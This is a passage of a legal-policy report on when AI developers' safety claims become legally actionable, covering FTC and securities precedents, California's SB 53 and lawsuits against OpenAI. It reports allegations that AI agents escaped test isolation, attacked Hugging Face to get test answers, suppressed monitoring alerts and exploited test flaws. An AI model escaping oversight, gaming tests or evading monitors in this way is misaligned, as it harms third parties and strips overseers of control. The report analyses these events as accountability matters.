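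The case against the drug company Eli Lilly is a closer parallel to AI safety because the company had a safeguard that failed by accident. Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take the antidepressant Prozac, and it told subscribers that it respected their privacy. In June 2001 an employee sent a message that revealed all 669 subscribers' email addresses to one another. The FTC argued that Eli Lilly had implied that it was taking appropriate steps to protect the information, and that it had not properly trained or supervised the employee.

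On that theory, a promise of protection implies reasonable safeguards but doesn't guarantee they will always work. If an AI developer wrote "we protect our models against misuse" and a skilled attacker got through, the statement might still have been true. It would be much harder to defend if an investigation found that the developer had barely tested its protections.

The FTC has also objected to companies changing their promises retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programs, rented out customers' information after promising not to share it without their consent. It then rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new version to information collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that this retroactive change was unfair.

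The Gateway Learning case is only a partial precedent for Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause. Gateway Learning still held information that customers had given it under its earlier promise, while most readers of a safety framework give the developer nothing in return. The comparison would be stronger for a business that had signed a long contract because of a safety commitment that the developer later dropped.

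These companies settled, so judges didn't decide whether the FTC's reasoning was right, but settlements can still have serious consequences. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Because the FTC based these cases on what companies had told people about their data, the cases would be less useful to someone who inferred from the title "privacy policy" alone that a website protected their information, as many people in Turow's surveys seem to have done.

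### Deceiving investors

Investors who sue for securities fraud have more to prove. In FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a March 2025 ruling about driverless taxis, Judge Shalina Kumar lists six elements:

- a material falsehood or misleading omission;
- intent or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter;
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance on the falsehood or omission;
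- a financial loss; and
- proof that the deception caused the loss.

Recklessness is much worse than carelessness. Kumar describes it as close to conscious disregard, which usually means someone ignored several obvious warning signs. A company that publishes a false safety claim because of poor internal communication could therefore deceive consumers under the FTC's test without defrauding investors.

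Only investors who bought or sold the security can bring a private suit under Rule 10b-5. The SEC can sue without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

A private company can also be liable for misleading investors. In 2018 the SEC sued Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its technology could do. Private investors who sue would usually have to show that they relied on the false statement themselves, whereas people who buy widely traded shares can argue that the market price reflected it. An AI developer could therefore be liable for misleading statements about its safeguards that private investors relied on, whether in a presentation or on a web page.

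The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows how a web page meant for customers can become the basis of a securities claim. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers received. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong passwords and limits on employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that the company often ignored its own password rules and gave far too many employees administrator rights.

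In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over SolarWinds' Security Statement. It didn't matter that the company had written the page mainly for customers, because investors could read it too. But he dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' risk factors, finding that the company had adequately warned investors about cyberattacks and did not have to revise the warning after two earlier incidents. He also dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company spoke generally about its commitment to security, because he considered those statements puffery.

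The company had written about security in three ways, and only its description of existing controls could support a fraud claim. The case never reached trial. The SEC and the defendants announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but in November the SEC agreed to drop the remaining claims, with no settlement conditions except a waiver of claims arising from the case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025).

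The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the dismissal was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. It can't bring the same claims against SolarWinds again. Engelmayer's reasoning doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. The SEC may now be less eager to bring such cases, but investors can still use the same argument.

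### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM shareholders sued, alleging that executives had misled them about the technology and the accident. In March 2025, Judge Kumar ruled on which of the shareholders' claims could continue.

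Cruise and GM had repeatedly described the cars as "fully driverless". The shareholders understood this to mean that the cars needed no human input, but alleged that remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed most of this claim because a reasonable investor would have understood the phrase to mean that nobody was sitting in the car ready to take over, which was true. She did not call the phrase puffery. Alston & Bird (2025) attributes the result to the companies' consistent explanations and their disclosure that they used remote operators.

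"Level 4" comes from a driving automation scale published by a society of automotive engineers. Within the conditions it is designed for, a Level 4 car must perform the whole driving task and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The shareholders alleged that Cruise's cars stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles, and needed remote workers to direct them 2–4% of the time. Kumar held that, if this was true, the cars plausibly weren't Level 4. The technical label was riskier than the more impressive-sounding phrase because the shareholders could compare the cars with a published standard.

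Pao and colleagues conclude that a company that adopts a term from a recognized standard can't then ignore the standard. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's RSP is RAND SL4. A developer that said it had reached SL4 would be making much the same kind of claim as Cruise. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's own term, so a court would probably look at how Anthropic defines it, just as Kumar looked at how GM explained "fully driverless". The court could hold Anthropic to that definition, but Anthropic has more control over what the definition requires.

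Kumar also dismissed the shareholders' challenge to the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver". The shareholders had described many frightening mistakes by the cars but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. An AI company that said its model was safer than its competitors' might be similarly hard to sue, since outsiders would need good evidence about its model and theirs.

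Dan Ammann, a former Cruise chief executive, had gone further than "fully driverless" and said the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought investors could reasonably take this to mean no human input at all. But the shareholders' claim failed because they hadn't shown that Ammann knew, or recklessly ignored, how much the cars depended on remote workers.

By contrast, the shareholders alleged that his successor, Kyle Vogt, received monthly reports on how often remote workers stepped in, and calls almost every night about cars that employees had to retrieve. Kumar let the "Level 4" claims continue against Cruise, its chief operating officer and Vogt, but not against GM's executives, who had apparently received less detailed information. In February 2026 she released GM and its executives from the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims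 Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026).

After the accident, Cruise had also told reporters that the car stopped on impact, without mentioning that it then dragged the woman. Cruise argued that these comments weren't connected with trading in GM shares. Kumar disagreed, because the comments appeared in widely read news outlets and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. An AI company's first account of a safety incident could therefore matter to investors even if its press office wrote it to calm the public.

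### Values, practices and disasters

Investors filed seven securities suits related to AI in 2023 and 15 in 2024, according to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026). Pao and colleagues count 16 in 2025. Judges in these cases often have to separate puffery from claims that investors can test.

*Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a suit against the online lender Upstart. The court treated the phrase "fairly magical" as puffery but allowed a claim over Upstart's statement that its AI had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit-scoring models. The court thought the advantage could be verified, even though Upstart hadn't put a number on it.

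Jacobsen and Liu describe a similar distinction in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (2026). Investors accused Tesla of exaggerating the abilities and safety of its self-driving technology. The judge found "superhuman" too vague to support a claim, but not the statement that the technology's safety "bears out in the statistics". A statement can be specific enough to support a claim without being false or fraudulent, however, and Tesla still won dismissal. Kumar notes, in distinguishing the case, that the investors had not identified documents informing its chief executive, Elon Musk, that the cars couldn't drive without intervention.

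Courts have usually treated corporate codes of conduct as puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated the company's code. Shareholders argued that the company's praise for its own ethics had misled them. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because a code of conduct sets out how employees should behave and does not report that they always behave that way. According to the law firm Benesch, the judges worried that allowing the claim could turn any breach of an ethics code into securities fraud.

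The Second Circuit took a similar view of Cigna, a health insurer that had broken Medicare rules after telling investors about its efforts to comply with them. Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, wrote for the court that such generic statements "do not invite reasonable reliance", which is close to saying they aren't assurances at all. Simpson Thacher's *Tentative and Generic Compliance-Related Statements Are Not Actionable Securities Fraud* (2019) reports that the judges called Cigna's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery.

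Cigna also described its compliance work in its annual reports, but stressed how many complicated regulations it faced. The judges thought this suggested "caution (rather than confidence)" (Dorsey & Whitney, 2019). The hedges helped Cigna because they changed what a reasonable investor would take the whole passage to mean.

The Second Circuit contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar company whose case it had decided in 2014. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock. Investors alleged that the company was already failing to stop serious pollution. The court held that the description could mislead investors even if the equipment and teams existed, because it suggested that these measures were reasonably effective.

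This is probably the most useful of these cases for AI safety. Suppose a developer truthfully writes that it has filters, access controls and a team watching for misuse, but leaves out that people routinely get past them. Investors could argue that the list implied the safeguards worked reasonably well. The developer would be in a stronger position if it had reported the failures alongside the list, as Anthropic did when it disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

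Even a code of conduct can contain claims that investors can test. The jewelry company Signet wrote in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined employees for misconduct, while investors alleged widespread sexual harassment. A federal court in New York twice refused to dismiss the investors' claim on the ground that these statements were puffery, the second time after the Cigna decision, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen note that Signet settled the suit for $240 million. The settlement also covered claims about Signet's lending business, so the full amount cannot be attributed to the code.

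Investors have had more success suing over specific safety claims after industrial disasters. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and cited an accident rate that it presented as better than the industry's. Investors alleged that the rate was false. In 2012 a federal judge let the case proceed, and the parties later settled for $265 million. "Safety comes first" would probably have been puffery if Massey had not offered the accident rate as evidence for it.

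Two weeks after the Massey explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. BP, which was drilling the well, had told investors that it was introducing a new safety management system across its operations. Investors alleged that the system didn't cover contractor-owned rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. In 2012 a federal judge in Texas dismissed many of the investors' claims about BP's general statements, but let them pursue some about the safety system. BP allegedly described a real system as covering more than it did. An AI company could do the same by describing a safeguard without saying that it applies only to some models or customers.

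In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, Vale, had reported that auditors had certified all the dams they inspected as stable. A federal judge in New York allowed investors to sue. The SEC brought its own case in 2022, alleging that Vale knew the dam didn't meet recognized safety standards and had obtained its certificates dishonestly, and Vale settled that case for $55.9 million in 2023. Much of the SEC's case concerned Vale's sustainability reports, which were voluntary publications somewhat like AI safety frameworks.

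If the allegations were right, these companies' statements were already misleading before anyone died. The disasters caused losses that investors could sue over and led investigators to uncover what the companies had known. An AI company could similarly publish a misleading safety statement for years without being sued, so readers can infer little from the absence of lawsuits about whether its statements are accurate.

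### Three sentences about a safeguard

Suppose an AI developer has a filter that is meant to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. The filter doesn't check requests that arrive through one of the company's business partners. In tests, it blocked 99% of plain requests but only 70% of those that used known jailbreaks. The company's chief executive has seen a report containing all of this. The company could describe the filter on its website in any of these ways:

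- "We have world-class protections against misuse."
- "We check every request for help with biological weapons."
- "In our tests, the filter blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons."

Investors who sued over "world-class protections" would probably lose, because a judge would treat the phrase as puffery, like "superhuman". The FTC would probably also ignore the statement on its own, but might consider it part of the overall impression if more specific claims surrounded it. A disclaimer elsewhere would make little difference, because the statement contains almost nothing definite enough to correct.

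"We check every request" is false. The FTC would presume that a safety claim mattered to customers and wouldn't need to show that the chief executive knew the truth. Investors would need evidence of knowledge or recklessness, which the report would provide. They would also have to show that the false statement cost them money. Pao and colleagues advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" because these can turn a general message into a testable claim.

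A statement elsewhere that "no safeguard is perfect" wouldn't stop this sentence from being misleading, because it would warn readers that the filter might miss something in a request, not that the company never checked some requests. The company would do better to explain that "every request" meant every request through its own app. If it explained this consistently, investors might have to accept that definition, as they did with "fully driverless". But the FTC would want the explanation to be prominent, ideally in the same sentence, because ordinary customers may not look for it in a long policy.

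The 99% figure is the most specific claim and is literally correct. It is still misleading, because readers would naturally think it covered the methods a determined attacker would use, and the company knew those methods worked far more often. Both the FTC and investors could object to the omission. A disclaimer that "test results may not predict real-world performance" would be a poor defense, since the company already had a test result showing the problem. The company also couldn't use the safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which doesn't protect a report of past results.

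The company could fix the sentence by publishing the 70% figure next to the 99%. Readers could then judge the filter for themselves, and the more specific statement would carry less legal risk. The company would still need to mention the unchecked requests, because readers could otherwise think the filter covered everyone who used the model.

Anthropic's statement that it "cannot make guarantees" about future attacks would be a better disclaimer than most, because it appears beside the forecast it qualifies. The statement should make it harder for a reader to argue that Anthropic promised its safeguards would always work. It wouldn't protect Anthropic if the company misdescribed its current safeguards.

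## What have the new AI laws and the first disputes shown?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties for a breach even if the company deceived no one. About six weeks after the requirement took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on another company, but the two laws he named in the caption of his complaint are older and much more general.

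### A duty to follow your own rules

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

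The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk from models it runs only internally. Legislators left the content to the developer, including where to set the thresholds and how strong the protections have to be.

SB 53 requires a company to keep its commitments but doesn't require the commitments to be any good. It works much like a city rule that makes every landlord post a boiler maintenance plan and follow it, but doesn't say how often a boiler needs servicing. A landlord who promised monthly inspections and did them every two months could be fined, while a neighbor who promised one inspection every five years and kept to it could not.

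A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 has no rule against loosening a framework, so a developer that met this requirement could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy. Readers could spend most of a month relying on a promise that the developer had already dropped.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much they involved outside evaluators. A company could apparently satisfy that last requirement by reporting that it involved no outside evaluators.

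A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. System cards began as voluntary documents, and a reader can't easily tell which sentences the law now requires. A company may drop the voluntary parts at any time but must keep the required ones.

These reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, which AGORA's text defines as making it available to third parties for purposes other than development or testing. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so state officials may know a good deal about an unreleased model while the public has only the general framework.

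Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general, but not an ordinary reader, could later compare the two versions.

### False statements about catastrophe

SB 53 bans two kinds of misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

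Unlike consumer and securities law, the bans apply even if nobody has bought a product or a share. The state could act, for example, if a company misled people living near its offices about the danger of its models. But those residents couldn't sue under SB 53 themselves, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

The bans also apply to a company's statements wherever it makes them. If its chief executive wrongly told an interviewer that the company had followed its framework, that could create much the same problem as a false sentence in a system card.

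SB 53 doesn't define what makes a statement "materially" misleading or specify who must be misled. Consumer law uses the standard of a reasonable customer, and securities law that of a reasonable investor. A safety framework has a much more mixed audience, which includes officials, AI researchers and people who have never used a chatbot. Anthropic's risk estimate of "very low (though not negligible)" could inform a researcher but only reassure everyone else. A court would have to decide whose understanding counted.

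The subject matter is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a company lied about how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the state would need to use another law.

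A company must meet both parts of the good-faith exception. An executive who sincerely believed that a model was safe because nobody had tested it would probably fail the second part. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about opinions in *Omnicare*.

The exception applies only to statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A company that misread its policy and honestly announced that it had complied might have a defense for the announcement but not for the breach.

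The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a leading developer unless it commits many violations. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer is bound by the first ban but faces no fine under that section for breaking it.

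Outsiders also struggle to find out whether a company has followed its framework. SB 53 tries to address this by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Without employees' reports, enforcement would depend largely on what companies chose to publish about themselves.

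### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and broadly follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The office can question whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas California's law mostly requires a company to describe its safeguards and do what it described. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

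A drawback of the EU approach is that people in Europe who see that a regulator has received the full framework may assume the regulator approved it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which covers a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI stressed that it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

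The evidence was mixed. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations.

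The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation on February 10, noting that such commitments were now legally binding in California. OpenAI denied breaking its framework and called the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI had put some safeguards in place. It lists training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, acting against suspicious accounts, and requiring heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. It says treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". If the framework required more than OpenAI activated, that phrase could mislead readers into thinking the company had complied.

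If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI may have broken two rules in SB 53, by failing to follow its framework and by making a misleading statement about having followed it. If OpenAI's reading is right, it broke neither. A court could also prefer the Midas Project's reading but accept that OpenAI's was reasonable. OpenAI would then have a good defense for the statement, but it would still have failed to comply with its framework.

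Suppose a framework requires extra monitoring for any dangerous model "in wide use", and the developer releases such a model to 5,000 paying customers without that monitoring. The developer says "wide use" means use by millions of people, while a critic says it means use by anyone outside the company. Both readings are possible, and a reader might have trusted the framework before the release because they assumed the stricter one.

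Areas of law differ in how they treat this kind of ambiguity. The FTC holds a company responsible for any reasonable reading of its claims, and courts interpreting contracts sometimes resolve an unclear term against whoever wrote it. But judges are often reluctant to penalize someone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53 doesn't say how to interpret an ambiguous framework, so a court would have to choose among these approaches.

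There is a good case for holding the company to the stricter reading, since it wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release. But a company that labels a model High as a precaution has been more careful than it had to be. If that label creates enforceable duties with uncertain limits, a court that reads those duties very broadly would be penalizing the company partly for its caution.

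The Midas Project couldn't force an answer. It couldn't sue under SB 53, and it couldn't inspect the full evidence because the system card contains only a summary of OpenAI's internal report on the safeguards. It could complain publicly and hope that the attorney general took an interest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on other customers' models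 or data.

OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21 and published a report on August 26. It said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. But the attack had already raised questions about its earlier statements, because OpenAI acknowledged that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

Fifteen states soon asked OpenAI to account for the breach, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

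Around the same time, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 25 to October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Misleading the public and endangering it are separate accusations, since a company could endanger the public while describing its practices accurately, or misdescribe practices that were safe enough.

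### What OpenAI allegedly got wrong

The deception claim concerns several assurances about how OpenAI developed and tested its models. The first three rows below come from the California Attorney General's account of those assurances. The last row is an allegation about the Preparedness Framework that Headwaters Wire reports.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | Why the state considers it misleading |
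|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight" | It ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from the victim |
| Its testing environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | Agents broke out in July, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
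| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and training, though it used them in released models |
| It monitored its models robustly | It failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for |

Bonta is challenging these statements under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by any business. His public nuisance claim concerns conduct that interferes with a community's shared rights, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI said anything false.

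The table gives the state's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words will matter a great deal. "We test models in isolated environments" would describe a practice, while "our environments prevent models from escaping" would be an assurance about the result, which a single escape could disprove. The first statement could still mislead readers if OpenAI knew that the isolation often failed. Investors made the same complaint about JinkoSolar's statements on its pollution controls.

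The allegation about missing safeguards resembles the BP case, in which a real safety system allegedly didn't cover the rig that exploded. OpenAI had safeguards on the models it released, but the state says the company removed them from the models it was experimenting with. The company may have had good reasons, because it can't learn how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to do anything dangerous. However, without safeguards, those tests depend much more on isolation and monitoring, and readers who knew only about the released models wouldn't have realized this.

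A reader could easily confuse the safeguards on OpenAI's products with those on its own research. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explains that its coding agents work in isolated environments, with network access off by default when they run in the cloud. This describes the product customers use and gives no assurance about OpenAI's research, but someone who read "isolated" and "disabled by default" might not think to ask whether the same safeguards apply there.

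The same system card reports that GPT-5.3-Codex twice found flaws in OpenAI's test setup during the simulated attacks and used them instead of the intended solution. After OpenAI fixed one of the flaws, the model kept trying similar things, without success. This was in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure supports Bonta's argument that OpenAI should have seen the danger coming, because the company had published an example of it. It also helps OpenAI a little on the deception claim, since specialists who read the card had some warning that the company's models looked for ways around a test environment.

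The monitoring allegation comes closest to what SB 53 was designed for. As in the cases on codes of conduct, breaking an internal rule doesn't by itself make a statement false. But if the state can show that OpenAI told the public it was carrying out the monitoring, the framework is good evidence of how people would have understood that statement. Under SB 53, the state wouldn't need to prove deception, only that OpenAI hadn't complied with its framework.

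The state would first have to establish which framework applies, since OpenAI wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California law. OpenAI could argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework isn't a breach of that document. The state could reply that the governance framework builds on the Preparedness Framework. A member of the public who read either one would probably have assumed that OpenAI was bound by it.

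### Eighty incidents or 27

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of saying too little since the attack. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove deception by itself. OpenAI might have used a narrower definition in public, or still have been investigating some of the incidents. How it presented the 27 matters most. If it wrote "Here are 27 incidents we have confirmed so far", readers would expect more. "We found 27 incidents" would suggest that there were no others, which would be a half-truth if OpenAI knew of another 50.

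SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, but three of the four types involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, depending on what the agents did to avoid notice and how dangerous a court considered it. A brief escape that harmed nobody probably wouldn't, even though researchers might learn a lot from it about whether the company's safeguards worked.

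The state says that OpenAI also resisted its investigation. In Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even an official with legal powers had trouble getting information beyond the company's public account, and everyone else has to rely on that account entirely.

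### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behavior since the attack. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the steps he described included publishing technical and independent reports. In a longer statement, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI said it had also notified affected organizations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems.

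Most of this concerns what OpenAI did afterward. It may well persuade a judge that OpenAI doesn't need a strict court order, but it doesn't answer the allegation that people received false assurances before July.

Pusateri also said that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosure of similar intrusions by its own models supports his point. But a problem that many labs share can still make one company's statement false. If other developers also promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, they may have the same legal problem.

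Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone, and a later finding, in an OpenAI research paper, that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both voluntarily, as far as the accounts of the lawsuit show. They are bad for OpenAI only because it had allegedly promised robust monitoring. Without such a promise, a company would have less to fear from admitting that its monitoring failed.

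Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is less than three weeks old, and these remain allegations.

### Why use the older laws?

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. SB 53 also leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, and the Attorney General didn't need it to sue an AI company over its safety statements.

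Under the older laws, he doesn't have to connect each statement to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which could be difficult when the attack that prompted the case exposed five datasets. The Unfair Competition Law also has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. And he can ask for much more than a fine. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

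The fines could be small or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every Californian who read a misleading statement, a million readers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. A court order is more likely than a fine to affect how OpenAI tests its models, unless the judge counts a very large number of violations.

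Public nuisance is the more unusual claim. If OpenAI had written in its framework that its experimental models would sometimes escape and attack other companies, nobody could have called that a misleading assurance. But it would have done nothing for Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take the risk. Disclosure protects people who can respond by selling their shares or choosing another product, and a nuisance claim is one way to protect those who can't.

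### Warnings as evidence

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, went further in a separate lawsuit, also filed in San Francisco, the same week that Anthropic amended its S-1 for the second time. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing technology that the companies can't control.

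They build much of their opening argument on the companies' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark, made before any of today's products existed, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and the warning in Anthropic's S-1 about damage too large to insure.

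In an October filing, Anthropic told investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI might be used against it in litigation. A little over two weeks later, these groups quoted that filing in court.

The groups accept that the warnings are true. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," Irreplaceable Education Fund and the others write. In a deception case, a clear warning would normally help a company because it told people about the danger. These plaintiffs argue that the companies acted unfairly by going ahead anyway, and a warning supports that claim because it shows that the company knew about the danger.

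It is uncertain how much this will help the groups. A general prediction about AI is weak evidence about any particular company's safeguards, and Altman's remark is more than a decade old. A company can also know that a technology is dangerous and still handle it reasonably, as a chemical plant operator can. The groups would have a stronger case if they identified a specific danger that a company had described in its own documents and then failed to deal with. Bonta has tried to do this with OpenAI's monitoring.

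## How do liability and reputation change what companies write?

A company whose safety statements may be used in a lawsuit or critical news coverage can protect itself by saying less, using vaguer words, reserving the right to change its commitments, or moving its ambitions into an unenforceable document. AI companies have done each of these to some extent. They rarely explain their choice of words, so outsiders usually have to guess how much legal concerns influenced it. Reputation also gives companies some reason to make clear commitments and keep them, because they want people to trust them and don't like missing goals they have announced.

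### Vaguer words

The most direct evidence is the advice that lawyers publish. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies about words such as "all" and "fully" and recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements. Their reason is that such language is hard to measure against a legal or industry definition, though it usually helps readers too.

Pao and colleagues also tell companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it and to use each term in the same sense everywhere, so they aren't advising companies to mislead anyone. If a company monitors most of its models, deleting "all" from "we monitor all our models" makes the sentence more accurate. But if the company does monitor all of them and a cautious lawyer deletes the word anyway, readers lose that information.

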